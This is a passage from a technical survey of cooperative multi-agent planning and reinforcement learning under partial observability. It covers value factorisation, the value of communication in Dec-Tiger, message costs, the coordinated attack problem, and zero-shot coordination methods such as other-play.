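| | Partner: large bin | Partner: small bin | Partner: recharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Large bin** | 10 | −10 | −10 |
| **Small bin** | −10 | 5 | 5 |
| **Recharge** | −10 | 5 | 5 |

A robot should go to the large bin if its partner does and stay away from it otherwise. But QMIX's condition requires a robot's ranking of the two bins to stay the same whatever its partner does, so no pair of functions can reproduce this table.

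If all nine combinations count equally in training, the closest fit that meets the condition gives 5 to the four combinations in which neither robot goes to the large bin. It gives −6, the average of one 10 and four −10s, to the other five. Both robots then avoid the large bin, and the team gets 5 instead of 10. Adding the agents' values leads to the same choice, because the large bin averages about −3.3 over the partner's actions and the alternatives average 0. The fit would improve if the robots went to the large bin together more often during training, but the low estimates lead them to avoid it.

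Gupta and colleagues note that two other methods, QTRAN and QPLEX, can represent more kinds of team value but are more complex. Their method, SACHI, keeps QMIX's condition and feeds information from teammates' observations into each agent's action values. It matched or beat the best of twelve other methods on each of five tasks. But its equations combine all the agents' current observations before any agent acts. If the team also does this after training, its members are communicating, which may account for part of the improvement.

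### When central training does not help

Some methods train the actor on the critic's estimate of an action instead of on the actual result. In these methods, giving the critic more information can make learning noisier. For example, in the last step of the three-step plan for Dec-Tiger, an agent that has heard the tiger on the left twice opens the right-hand door. A critic that is also given the tiger's location and the partner's action values this choice at 20 about 70% of the time, 9 about 25% of the time, and around −100 in nearly all other cases. A critic given only what the agent has heard always values it at 11.1, the average of those estimates.

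The agent can't tell these cases apart, so it can only act on the average. The central critic may still be easier to train, because the average changes whenever the partner's policy does, while the reward for a given tiger position and pair of actions stays the same.

A critic whose input includes the state but not the agents' histories can also be systematically wrong. In Dec-Tiger, its input would include the tiger's location but not what the agents have heard, so its estimate would be the same after two useful noises as after none. If training relied on these estimates, listening would appear to lose 2 points for no benefit.

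Hu and Foerster's Hanabi experiments tested other kinds of central training, also with mixed results. With two players, agents that learned a joint value by adding their own values averaged 23.83 points, and agents that learned separately averaged 23.77, a difference within the margin of error. With four players, the joint value clearly helped, raising the average from 21.99 to 23.03. Training the Simplified Action Decoder to also predict hidden features of the game raised its score with two players but lowered it with three, four and five.

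### What learning can guarantee

None of these learning methods guarantees how close a team will get to the best joint policy or how much experience it will need. No efficient method could give such guarantees for every Dec-POMDP, because a planner with the model could generate experience from it and run the learner on that experience, which would make planning efficient too.

For some teams that share information, algorithms can be guaranteed to learn a near-optimal plan. *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures* (Liu, You and Zhang, 2026) builds on earlier work in which Liu and Zhang gave algorithms for such teams. The computing time and the amount of experience needed both grow *quasi-polynomially*, or roughly like $n^{\log n}$ for a problem of size $n$. For $n=1{,}000$, this is about 10³⁰ if the logarithm has base 2, compared with about 10³⁰¹ for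 $2^n$. This growth is much slower than exponential, but it doesn't guarantee a practical running time.

The first condition is that the public belief must not depend on the policies the agents have used. Sharing everything one step late satisfies this condition, but a two-step delay generally does not, as the example of the scout and the medic showed.

The observations must also be informative. For any two beliefs $b$ and $b'$ about the state, the resulting distributions of joint observations, $Ob$ and $Ob'$, have to differ by at least a fixed fraction $\kappa>0$ of the difference between the beliefs:

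$$\|Ob-Ob'\|_1\ \ge\ \kappa\,\|b-b'\|_1.$$

In Dec-Tiger, this fraction is 0.7 when both agents listen. It is zero after an agent opens a door, because the noises then carry no information, so standard Dec-Tiger fails the condition.

If observations are always informative, old ones soon stop mattering, so the coordinator can plan from just the recent steps of the public record. The number of steps it needs grows only logarithmically with the problem's size. Each step multiplies the number of possible records, which gives the $n^{\log n}$.

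Finally, the team needs an efficient way to choose the prescriptions at each step. Even when the agents share old data, their latest observations remain private, and the choice can still be as hard as the map-colouring game. The guarantees for teams therefore assume extra structure that makes this choice easier.

The 2026 paper lets the agents learn what to share as well. At each step, some information becomes public under a fixed rule, then each agent decides which of its remaining private information to publish, and finally everyone acts. If $r_t$ is the team's reward and $k_t$ the penalty for the extra messages, the aim is to maximise

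$$E\Big[\sum_t(r_t-k_t)\Big].$$

Liu and colleagues show that this problem is intractable in general if the fixed rule alone gives the team a *non-classical* information structure. In such a structure, one agent's action can affect what another observes without the second agent knowing what the first knew. Liu and colleagues therefore focus on *quasi-classical* structures, which are the partially nested structures described earlier.

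Optional messages can spoil this structure. Suppose an office robot reports its battery level only when it is low. Its partner can infer from silence that the battery is fine, but only by knowing the robot's reporting rule, so the public belief again depends on the policies. Liu and colleagues give conditions under which the extra sharing preserves the quasi-classical structure, and show that violating these conditions can make the problem intractable. For several examples that meet the conditions, they prove that a team can learn both what to share and how to act in quasi-polynomial time.

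These guarantees don't cover Hanabi, because what a red hint reveals depends on the players' convention. The proofs apply to teams whose members have little need to signal, and the systems that have learned to signal well have no comparable guarantee.

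## How much full communication is worth

In a fully communicating team, every agent passes on each observation as soon as it arrives, without penalty or error. The agents then all know the same history of joint actions and joint observations, so they can use the lone agent's update formula to keep a shared belief about the state. The team can therefore plan as a lone agent would, by choosing the best joint action for each belief.

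If communication is instant and free, the team's problem becomes an ordinary POMDP, called an MPOMDP. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* cites a 2002 proof by Pynadath and Tambe that the agents can then do no better than to share their observations at every step.

Agents that share all their observations may still be uncertain about the true state. If both agents in Dec-Tiger hear the tiger on the left and tell each other, they can both be only 97% sure that it is there.

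### The order of values

Let $V_{\text{none}}$ be the value of the best joint policy when the agents share nothing, $V_k$ its value when they share everything $k$ steps late, $V_{\text{full}}$ its value when they share everything at once, and $V_{\text{state}}$ its value when they all see the state. For the same world, rewards and horizon,

$$V_{\text{none}}\ \le\ V_{k+1}\ \le\ V_k\ \le\ V_{\text{full}}\ \le\ V_{\text{state}}.$$

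Shortening the delay in sharing information never lowers the value of the best policy. With a delay of $k$ steps, each agent knows everything it would know with a delay of $k+1$, and more. It can ignore the extra information and follow the best policy for the longer delay, so the agents take the same actions and earn the same reward. By the same argument, late sharing is worth at least as much as no sharing, and full sharing is worth at least as much as late sharing. Lauri and Oliehoek (2020), in *Multi-agent active perception with prediction rewards*, make the point in terms of sets: the best centralised strategy can't be worse than the best decentralised one, because every decentralised strategy is also a centralised one.

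The last inequality compares the fully communicating team with one that also sees the state. The second team can ignore the state, so its value is at least as high. Once the agents know the state, their past observations don't help them predict what will happen next, so they are solving a Markov decision process.

For a given sharing rule, the coordinator's dynamic program finds the best joint policy that the rule allows, so it reaches $V_{\text{none}}$ for a team that shares nothing and $V_k$ for one that shares $k$ steps late. The coordinator adds no information, so only a more generous sharing rule can move a team up this order.

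Searches such as MAA* take their optimistic bounds from the upper end of this order. These bounds are poor guides for choosing actions, though, because a planner that assumes the tiger's location will be known one step from now assigns little value to listening for it.

### Dec-Tiger with and without sharing

How far apart these values lie depends on the problem. In Dec-Tiger they lie very far apart:

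| Steps | No sharing | Sharing one step late | Full sharing | Tiger in view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −4 | −4 | 10.82 | 40 |
| 3 | 5.19 | 8.82 | 13.02 | 60 |
| 8 | 12.22 | 23.63 | 47.72 | 160 |
| 9 | 15.57 | 30.11 | 53.47 | 180 |
| 10 | 15.18 | 34.59 | 60.51 | 200 |

*A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* gives the values for no sharing and full sharing for horizons of eight steps or more. It lists the agents' hearing accuracy as 0.75, but its values match the standard accuracy of 0.85. The values for late sharing come from the coordinator's dynamic program, with the same payoffs.

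Three steps are few enough to see where the gap comes from. In every column but the last, the team listens twice, for a reward of −4, and the rest of its reward depends on the third step. Agents that share nothing each open a door only if their own two noises agree, and both open the treasure door 52% of the time. The fully communicating team hears four noises between them and opens a door unless the noises split two against two, which happens about 10% of the time. It finds the treasure 89% of the time, and its members never open different doors.

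Sharing helps here by letting the agents act on the same information and by giving them more of it. To separate these effects, suppose both agents could hear the first agent's noises but neither could use the second's. Each would always know what the other was about to do, and the three-step plan would be worth 8.82. Acting on the same information therefore accounts for 3.6 of the 7.8 points between no sharing and full sharing, even though the agents have no more information than one agent has alone. The other 4.2 points come from also using the second agent's noises.

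Late sharing also gives 8.82 over three steps, but for a different reason. When the agents choose, the first pair of noises is public and the second is still private. The best prescriptions ignore the private noises, so the team acts as a fully communicating team would have one step earlier. Over two steps, late sharing doesn't help, because the only noises that matter are shared too late to use.

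The gap grows with the horizon because the fully communicating team can often open a door after listening once. In the long run, that team earns about 6.5 points per step, while a team that shares nothing earns about 1.7. Without sharing, the total drops slightly from nine steps to ten. Nine steps fit three rounds of the three-step plan, worth 3 × 5.19 = 15.57, but the team must still act on the tenth step, and even listening loses 2 points.

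In other problems the loss is small or zero. Lauri and Oliehoek study teams whose members gather observations separately and pool them only at the end, to estimate something hidden. Planning is easier if each agent instead makes its own prediction at the end and the team receives the average score. They prove that the loss from this change is bounded and give a condition under which it is zero. With two sensors that are each right 85% of the time, a guess based on both is also right 85% of the time, because when the sensors disagree, the team can only guess at random. With three sensors, a majority vote is right 94% of the time, so separate guesses lose nine percentage points.

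### Messages with a price

Few teams can share everything for nothing. Messages use up bandwidth and battery, take time to compute, and may reveal something to a competitor. Goldman and Zilberstein model this with the *Dec-POMDP-Com*, which adds two elements to a Dec-POMDP for two agents:

- $\Sigma$ is the set of messages, including a null message that means "nothing sent".
- $C_\Sigma$ is the price of each message. The null message is free.

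At each step, each agent acts, observes, and then sends a message, which arrives immediately. A policy now has two parts. One gives an action based on everything the agent has observed and every message it has received, and the other gives a message. Goldman and Zilberstein mostly assume that if either agent starts an exchange, both reveal what they know and the team is penalized once.

They prove that if all messages carry the same penalty and the agents' observations together determine the state, passing on the latest observation is at least as good as sending any other message, including promises and instructions, so the choice of language doesn't matter much. If penalties differ, a shorter message may be better, such as only one of a robot's two coordinates or just its distance from a landmark.

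Whether to send anything depends on how much the message would change what the team does next. Let $h_i$ be what agent $i$ has seen and heard so far. With $c$ as the price, agent $i$ should start an exchange if

$$E\big[V_{\text{exchange}}-V_{\text{silence}}\mid h_i\big]\ >\ c,$$

where the two values are what the team can expect from here on, before the price, with and without the exchange.

Suppose two robots have agreed to meet halfway across a grid, and the team loses 1 point with each step. One robot has slipped several times and is behind schedule. If it expects the meeting to take six more steps at the agreed place but only four at a new place nearer to it, telling its partner is worth up to 2 points. If it is on schedule and expects its partner to be too, a message would change nothing, so it is worth nothing.

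The value of silence is hard to work out because it depends on what the partner infers from it. The two rescuers described earlier enter a door at the same moment, with signals that are right 80% of the time. Without a message, the best they can do is 0. If the first rescuer always radios the signal and both follow it, they average 6 before any deduction for sending, so the message is worth sending if it takes up to 6 points off their score. But they could also agree that the first rescuer radios only when the signal points right, and that silence means left. They still average 6 but send a message only half the time, so each message can now take off up to 12 points. The team therefore has to plan when to send messages and how to act on them together.

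### Planning when to talk

Goldman and Zilberstein (2008), in *Communication-Based Decomposition Mechanisms for Decentralized MDPs*, make this more manageable by treating each exchange as a fresh start. They assume that neither agent affects the other's part of the world and that an exchange reveals the whole state. Between exchanges, each agent follows a local plan that specifies what to do and when to call the next exchange. If the team has just exchanged information at step $t$ in state $s$, and the next exchange comes at step $t'$, then

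$$V_t(s)=\max_{\text{local plans}}\;E\Big[\sum_{u=t}^{t'-1}R(s_u,a_u)-c+V_{t'}(s_{t'})\Big].$$

If the horizon ends before anyone calls an exchange, the last two terms drop out.

A search over all pairs of local plans finds the best solution but is feasible only for small problems. Goldman and Zilberstein therefore offer two shortcuts. The planner can consider only local plans that head for a particular place or goal, which makes the computing time polynomial in the number of states. Or a human expert can supply the local plans, so the planner only has to compute when the exchanges happen. Both shortcuts may miss the best joint policy, since it may need local plans that were left out.

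### Why a price leaves the problem as hard as before

Free messages can make planning far easier. If the agents' observations together determine the state and messages cost nothing, every agent can know the state at every step, and planning drops from NEXP-complete to P-complete.

This advantage disappears in the worst case if sending a message carries a penalty. The penalty is part of the problem's definition and can be so high that no message is ever worth sending, which leaves the team with an ordinary Dec-POMDP. An algorithm that solves every problem with message penalties must therefore also solve every ordinary Dec-POMDP, so it can't be faster in the worst case than an algorithm for problems without messages.

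Allowing messages that carry a penalty doesn't make the problem harder, because a planner can rewrite the messages as ordinary actions and observations. Goldman and Zilberstein do this by adding one bit to the state. When the bit is 0, the agents act on the world as usual. When it is 1, each agent's action is to name its latest observation, its partner observes what it named, and the bit returns to 0. The rewritten problem is only slightly larger, so it stays in the same complexity class.

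This describes the hardest cases. When the penalty for communicating is modest, a team may exchange information so often that it rarely has to plan far ahead without new information.

### Communication that comes and goes

In a Dec-POMDP-Com, agents can always communicate if they accept a deduction from their reward. In practice, they may be out of range or their signal may be jammed. *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* introduces a model for such teams, the *semi-decentralised* POMDP. At each step, any connected agents copy their whole memories to a shared blackboard, read what is on it, and choose their actions using a joint policy for all connected agents. The others act on their own memories.

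How long an agent stays cut off is random, and the probabilities can depend on the state and the agents' actions. This is the main difference from older models, in which the agents' actions don't affect their chances of communicating later. In this model, a robot can drive to a hilltop to get a signal, and a planner can calculate whether the detour is worthwhile.

The model is a Dec-POMDP when no agents are ever connected and an MPOMDP when all agents always are. The paper shows that the model also covers sharing information after a fixed delay and sending messages that each incur a penalty. Planning in this model is NEXP-complete, as it is for a Dec-POMDP.

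The paper compares three kinds of team on versions of standard benchmarks, with exact planning for each:

| Problem | When agents can share | Steps | Never share | Sometimes share | Always share | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec-Tiger | Both listen (75% chance) | 10 | 15.18 | 34.72 | 60.51 | 43% |
| Firefighting | Both at the same house | 5 | −7.07 | −7.07 | −6.98 | 0% |
| Box pushing | Both on marked squares | 4 | 98.59 | 99.56 | 99.56 | 100% |
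| Mars rovers | Near an undrilled drill site | 6 | 18.62 | 20.06 | 20.07 | 99.6% |
| Mars rovers | Near an unsurveyed survey site | 6 | 18.62 | 18.62 | 20.07 | 0% |
| Evacuation | One has arrived, the other is a cell away | 7 | 3.27 | 6.36 | 6.62 | 92% |

The last column shows how much of the distance between never sharing and always sharing the middle team makes up.

The two rows for the Mars rovers have the same world and the same values for no communication and full communication, and differ only in where the rovers can talk. Drilling takes both rovers at once, while one rover can survey a site alone. A link at the drill sites is therefore available when the rovers need to coordinate, and is worth almost as much as a permanent one. A link at the survey sites is worth nothing over five or six steps and a little over four.

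In the evacuation problem, a medical aircraft and a ship must pick up a patient on one island and deliver them to a hospital on another. Each knows only whether it has reached its own destination. They earn 5 for a joint pickup and 12 for a joint delivery, lose 0.3 at every step, and lose 6 if one of them tries to load or unload alone. Over six steps, all three teams earn about 3.2, which is the 5 for a pickup minus 1.8 for the steps. A seventh step makes delivery possible, but the aircraft then needs to know whether the ship has arrived, and the team that can't ask earns about half as much as the other two.

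The paper reports that the middle team gets 96% of the central value here, but the 92% in the table is a fairer measure because the never-sharing team already gets nearly half of that value.

The middle figure for Dec-Tiger looks too low for the rule the paper describes. Suppose the agents listen until the link works and their two latest noises agree, then both open the other door and start again. With a link that works 75% of the time, this plan earns 36.5 over eight steps, more than the 27.2 the paper gives as the optimum. The experiment's link may have worked less often than the description suggests. If so, a true 75% link would close more of the gap than the table shows.

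### What separate control costs in maintenance

These benchmarks are tiny, so planners can solve them exactly. Larger teams have to learn, so a poor result may come from the learning method rather than a lack of communication. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Bhustali, Morato and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects together on a system small enough to have a near-optimal central plan for comparison.

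The system has four components, each with its own agent. Each component is undamaged, badly damaged or failed, and its agent can do nothing, inspect it or repair it. Inspections of components that haven't failed are right about 80% to 90% of the time. The team pays for inspections and repairs, for setting up each round of work, and for the risk that the whole system fails. The system runs as long as at least $k$ components work. With $k=4$ it is a series system, where any single failure stops it, and with $k=1$ it is a parallel system, where one working component is enough.

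Bhustali and colleagues define the price of decentralisation as the extra cost relative to the best central plan:

$$\Delta=\frac{C_{\text{dec}}-C^*}{C^*}.$$

They estimated $C^*$ with SARSOP, a planner for single-agent POMDPs, and trained seven multi-agent learning methods ten times each. These are the results for each method's best run:

| Components that must work | Central cost | Mean extra cost | Mean $\Delta$ | Smallest $\Delta$ |
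|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 747.5 | 2.0 | 0.3% | About 0 |
| 3 of 4 | 303.9 | 6.6 | 2.2% | 1.7% |
| 2 of 4 | 138.6 | 7.8 | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| 1 of 4 | 50.4 | 5.2 | 10.3% | 6.3% |

In the series system, every component has to work, so an agent is nearly always right to maintain its own. In the parallel system, the agents have to decide which of them will maintain their components. The best central plan maintains the first two components and lets the other two, which are more expensive to repair, fail.

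The percentages rise steadily as the system needs fewer working components, partly because the central cost they are measured against falls. The absolute extra cost is highest when two components have to work.

The best decentralised plan for the parallel system uses no inspections. The first two agents each repair their component every five steps, one starting at step 4 and the other at step 7, so the repairs never coincide. The agents learned this timetable during training and follow it instead of exchanging messages. Neither agent can see a clock, but without inspections, an agent's belief about its component changes in the same way after every repair, so the agent can use that belief to keep time.

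### Missing information or imperfect learning

The 10.3% is not all due to missing information. If $C_{\text{best}}$ is the cost of the best possible decentralised plan, the extra cost of any learned plan has two parts:

$$C_{\text{dec}}-C^*=\underbrace{(C_{\text{best}}-C^*)}_{\text{missing information}}+\underbrace{(C_{\text{dec}}-C_{\text{best}})}_{\text{imperfect learning}}.$$

Nobody computed $C_{\text{best}}$ for this system, so we can't say exactly how large each part is. But $C_{\text{best}}$ is at most 53.58, the cost of the best learned plan in the parallel system. Missing information therefore adds at most 6.3% to the cost of SARSOP's plan, and possibly much less. The worst of the seven methods, a value decomposition network, reached 58.18, and at least 4.6 of its 7.8 points of extra cost come from imperfect learning.

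In one of the seven methods, the agents see everything but choose their actions separately. They could in principle copy the best central plan exactly, yet they still end up 6.8% above it. The mean of 10.3% includes this method. For the other six, whose agents act only on local information, the mean is 10.9%.

The results for three out of four components support the same conclusion. Two fully central learning methods, which had all the information and used a single policy for everyone, did 2.6% and 2.9% worse than SARSOP's plan. The best decentralised method did 1.7% worse, so a better learning method was worth more there than better information.

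Some of the learning loss comes from value factorisation, which has the same problem here as with the two office robots. Suppose two components have failed, the system runs if either one works, a repair costs 1, and a system failure costs 10. Both agents can see all of this, and the best plan is for exactly one of them to repair, at a cost of 1. Averaged over the other agent's two options, repairing scores −1.5 and doing nothing scores −5.5, so with a value decomposition network both agents repair, at a cost of 2.

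The central baseline may not be optimal either. For the parallel system, SARSOP's plan costs 50.41, but SARSOP guarantees only that no plan costs less than 43.67. If a better central plan exists, decentralisation raises the cost by more than the table shows.

### Why central control may still be impractical

For two agents, full communication makes plans better and easier to compute. On ten-step Dec-Tiger, the exact planner took less than a second for the team that shares everything and 271 seconds for the team that shares nothing.

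That advantage disappears as the team grows, because a central planner has to compare joint actions. Four components with three actions each have 81 joint actions, but 100 components have about 5 × 10⁴⁷. The number of joint states grows in the same way, and four components were the most that SARSOP could handle. Learning methods with separate policies have handled systems of 100 components, but there was no optimal plan to compare their results with.

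Under a central plan, every observation also has to arrive before the team can act, so a saturated network or a jammed signal can leave all the agents without instructions. If the channel is unreliable, the agents may also disagree about which information is public.

For a large system, the realistic alternative to decentralised learning is often a simple rule rather than an optimal central plan. Bhustali and colleagues also searched for the best rule of the kind engineers use, with a fixed inspection interval and a damage threshold for repairs. In the parallel system, this rule cost 70.19. The best decentralised plan cost 24% less, even without communication between the agents.

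## When the public record or the conventions are not shared

The agents can do without a real coordinator only if they all calculate from the same public record and follow the same plan. In the earlier example of two radio devices, suppose each attempt to send carries a penalty of 0.4. Device 2 has just sent successfully, so it is device 1's turn. Device 1 sends and finds the channel busy, and under the best rule both should now wait two steps. But if device 2 fails to detect the attempt, it calculates as if device 1 had nothing to send and it were now device 2's turn. It puts the probability that the channel is idle at 0.625, so sending a packet appears to gain 0.225 on average. The true probability is 0.25, so sending actually loses 0.15 on average. The devices now hold different public beliefs, and neither has detected the mismatch.

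### Two generals and a messenger

Team members can confirm every message, but confirmations can get lost too. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) analyses this difficulty through the *coordinated attack problem*, which Gray introduced in 1978. Two divisions of an army are camped on hills on either side of an enemy. They win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone loses. The generals have no plan yet and can communicate only by a messenger, who may get lost or be captured.

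General A sends the message "attack at dawn", and it arrives. A doesn't know that it arrived, so B sends a confirmation. That arrives too, but B doesn't know it, so A has to confirm the confirmation. Halpern and Moses prove by induction that no number of deliveries is enough for an attack that is certain to be joint:

1. If no message arrives, B doesn't know about the plan, so there is no attack.
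2. Suppose $k$ deliveries are never enough, but some protocol leads to an attack after $k+1$.
3. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, and so would attack even if it were lost.
4. Since neither general ever attacks alone, the other must also attack if the last message is lost. Then $k$ deliveries were enough after all, which contradicts step 2.

Each delivered message adds one level of knowledge. First B knows the plan, then A knows that B knows it, and so on, but common knowledge requires every level. Halpern and Moses show that if messages can always fail, they can't create common knowledge that wouldn't have arisen without them. No protocol can guarantee even the weaker goal that if one general attacks, the other eventually will too.

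Uncertain timing causes the same trouble even when every message arrives. Suppose a message takes either no time or exactly one second. The sender has to wait a second to be sure the receiver has it. The receiver can't tell which delay occurred, so it has to wait another second to be sure that the sender is sure. Each further level of certainty takes another second, without end, so the message never becomes common knowledge. If delivery always takes exactly one second, the message becomes common knowledge after that second. It also becomes common knowledge if the agents share a clock and the message includes its sending time. The delayed-sharing rules described earlier work because the delay is exact and all the agents count the same steps.

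### What a team can do without certainty

A team that wants a high average reward doesn't need a guarantee. In *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, Morris and Shin (1996) add probabilities and payoffs to the generals' problem. The enemy is prepared with probability $\delta$, and only the first general can observe whether it is. Each messenger gets lost with probability $\varepsilon$. A joint attack on an unprepared enemy earns 1, any other attack loses $M$, and staying put earns 0.

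If messengers are reliable enough, the first general should attack whenever the enemy is unprepared, and the second should attack after receiving at least one message. This plan is worth

$$(1-\delta)\big[(1-\varepsilon)-\varepsilon M\big].$$

With $\delta=0.2$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $M=20$, the value is 0.632, compared with 0.8 for a perfect channel. If the first general waits for a confirmation before attacking, the value drops to 0.626, because the confirmation may get lost and leave the second general to attack alone. If the first general instead sends three messengers at once, and each fails independently of the others, all three fail only once in a million times and the value rises to almost 0.8.

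The best plan is a pair of prescriptions that a coordinator with no public information could have chosen. So the coordinator's method still works with an unreliable channel, as long as the planner treats a received message as the receiver's private information. Device 2 went wrong because its plan assumed it would detect every attempt.

The shared reward also matters. Suppose the first general has sent one messenger and heard nothing back. The chance that the message was lost is slightly over one half. Attacking has an expected value of about −9.55, but holding back is worse, at −9.95, because the second general may be attacking alone. If each general counted only the losses of their own division, holding back would be worth 0. Morris and Shin show that with such payoffs the generals never attack, however reliable the messengers are.

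For self-interested agents, game theorists replace common knowledge with *common p-belief*. *Common p-Belief* (Kajii and Morris, 1997) defines it as everyone believing something with probability at least $p$, everyone believing with probability at least $p$ that everyone does, and so on without end. In games with finitely many players and actions, agents can coordinate approximately if $p$ is close enough to 1. A team whose members reliably follow their instructions doesn't need common p-belief.

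People also seem able to coordinate. *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge* (Lederman 2017) cites several experiments in which many participants did the equivalent of attacking after a few messages. Lederman attributes the paradox to the assumption that the generals have common belief in each other's rationality, which real people may well lack.

### Planning from different records

*Towards Optimal Performance and Action Consistency Guarantees in Dec-POMDPs with Inconsistent Beliefs* (Shimron and Indelman, 2025) presents a method for two agents who know their records differ. Each agent tries to work out which joint action would be best given both agents' observations, and whether its partner will reach the same answer.

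Suppose two robots are looking for fires. The chance of a fire was originally 50% in the right-hand cell and 85% in the lower cell. Each robot has since taken one private reading of the right-hand cell, with a sensor that is correct 75% of the time. Both should now inspect whichever cell is more uncertain given both readings. The first robot's reading was "empty", and it proceeds as follows:

1. **List what the partner may have seen.** The partner's reading was "empty" with probability 0.625 and "fire" with probability 0.375.
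2. **Find the best joint action in each case.** Two "empty" readings would lower the chance of a fire on the right to 10%, so the lower cell would be more uncertain. Conflicting readings would leave it at 50%, so the right-hand cell would be. Inspecting the lower cell is therefore best with probability 0.625.
3. **Choose or communicate.** The robot accepts the likeliest joint action if its probability is at least $1-\epsilon$, for a threshold $\epsilon$ that the user sets. With $\epsilon=0.4$ it chooses the lower cell, and with $\epsilon=0.3$ it communicates.
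4. **Predict the partner's choice.** The robot repeats the first three steps from the partner's position, once for each reading the partner may have. With $\epsilon=0.4$, the partner chooses the lower cell either way, since two "fire" readings would also make the right-hand cell the more certain one. The robots are sure to agree.

If each robot had planned from its own record, both would have gone right, so they would have agreed on an action that is probably wrong.

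The robots also have a reason to communicate even when they choose the same action, because each has only its own readings to interpret the result. The robot therefore estimates how much its partner's data would change the expected reward. In the experiments, it communicates if this change, as a fraction of the expected reward, exceeds a second threshold $\delta$, although the formal definition reverses the inequality.

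If the probability in step 2 is 1, the chosen action is certain to be the best one for the combined record. "Best" here means best among fixed sequences of actions, which don't adapt to later observations. If the probability in step 4 is 1, agreement is certain. When the probabilities are lower, Shimron and Indelman multiply them to get the probability that the robots agree on the best action. This is valid only if the two events are independent, which they may not be, because both depend on what the partner saw. If each has probability 0.7, the product is 0.49, but the true probability could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7.

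They tested the method on a 4 by 4 grid, with two unshared observations per agent and four rounds of planning:

| Method | Communication | Mismatched choices | Return, judged on the full record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always share | 100% | 0% | −7.44 |
| Never share | 0% | 50% | −7.57 |
| Earlier method that checks only agreement | 12.5% | 25% | −7.55 |
| New method, $\delta=0.1$ | 12.5% | 25% | −7.45 |
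| New method, $\delta=0.05$ | 62.5% | 25% | −7.42 |

A little communication halves the mismatches, but the earlier method does that equally well. The new method gets a better return, but the difference of 0.1 is smaller than the reported spreads of 0.4 to 0.5. The threshold was also very lenient, since $\epsilon=0.8$ allowed a robot to act on a joint action that had only a 20% chance of being the best.

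The method assumes that any message an agent decides to send arrives instantly and without error, so the generals' problem doesn't arise. It also requires considering every pair of possible records, which means over a million pairs when each agent has ten unshared yes-or-no observations.

### Partners with different conventions

Agents with identical records can still misread each other if they follow different plans. Nayyar and Teneketzis give a small example. The first agent sees a bit, 0 or 1, and names a bit. The second agent hears only the named bit and must state the sum of the two bits. In one perfect plan, the first agent repeats the bit it saw and the second doubles what it hears. In another, the first agent names the opposite bit, so the sum is always 1, and the second always answers 1. If one agent follows the first plan and its partner follows the second, the answer is always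 off by one.

Agents that learn together in self-play settle on one of many possible plans, often by chance. To test whether their skills transfer, researchers pair agents from separate training runs, a method called *cross-play*. *Zero-shot coordination* is the problem of training agents to do well with such partners from the first game, with no chance to adapt.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with ten levers. Two players each pull a lever and score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Two players trained together will settle on one of the 1-point levers, but a partner from another training run will have settled on the same lever only a ninth of the time, so players from different runs will average 0.11 points. Players who have not trained together should pull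 the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one they can single out without first agreeing on names for the levers.

### Other-play

Hu and colleagues turned this idea into a training method called *other-play*. It uses the *symmetries* of a problem, which are ways of relabelling its states, actions and observations that leave its probabilities and rewards unchanged. In Hanabi, swapping red and blue everywhere is a symmetry, and the five colours can be ordered in 120 ways.

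Training works like self-play, with two extra steps:

1. Before each game, draw a random relabelling for each agent. What one agent sees as red, its partner may see as blue.
2. During the game, translate each agent's observations into its own labels, and translate its actions back.
3. Update the policies from the team's score as usual.

If $\phi$ is a random symmetry, the agents maximise

$$E_{\phi}\big[V(\pi_1,\phi(\pi_2))\big],$$

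the average value of playing with a partner who has the same policy under different labels. A policy of pulling one particular 1-point lever now scores 0.11 in training too, so the agents learn to pull the 0.9 lever. In Hanabi, a convention that gives red hints a special meaning can't survive, because the partner may see the hint as any colour.

Hu and colleagues trained twelve Hanabi agents with each of four methods, varying the network design and the random seed. All four start from the Simplified Action Decoder, and two also train the agents to predict whether their cards are playable:

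| Training | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified Action Decoder | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| With other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The first row shows that self-play scores predict little about play with strangers. Other-play removes much of the gap between the two, with almost no loss in self-play. But it can't remove conventions that treat all the colours alike. For example, one agent trained with other-play used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card".

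Other-play also needs someone to supply the symmetries, and it can leave ties. Suppose one lever always gives a reward of 0.9 and another gives 1.8 half the time. No relabelling turns one into the other, yet both average 0.9, so separate training runs may settle on different levers. In *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) show that such ties keep other-play from being optimal, contrary to what Hu and colleagues had argued. They prove that adding a tie-breaking rule makes it optimal in their formal version of the problem. But zero-shot coordination was meant to avoid arbitrary tie-breaking, so they conclude that their formal version does not capture that aim.

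### Off-belief learning

*Off-belief learning*, which Hu and another group of colleagues introduced in 2021, doesn't need a list of symmetries. As Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, describe it, the method trains a new policy on the assumption that all past actions came from a fixed reference policy and that all future ones will come from the new policy. With a reference that acts at random, it works like this:

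1. At each decision, compute a belief about what is hidden, as if everyone had acted at random so far. A random hint reveals only its literal content.
2. Starting from that belief, estimate the result of each action if everyone follows the new policy afterwards.
3. Make the new policy favour the best action, and repeat until it stops changing.

In ordinary self-play, what an action reveals depends on the policy that the agents are still learning, so separate runs can end up giving the same action different meanings. Here the reference policy fixes what past actions reveal. The agents' best choices can then be worked out backwards from the last step, as for a single agent, and separate runs should arrive at the same policy unless there are ties. However, the agents give up some useful signals. With a random reference policy, for example, a red hint can't come to mean "play your newest card",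 however well that would work.

According to Benintendi and colleagues, a simpler method by Forkel and colleagues (2026) achieves the best Hanabi cross-play between agents from different training runs. The method gives agents an unusually large bonus for varied behaviour during training.

### Looking at the same thing

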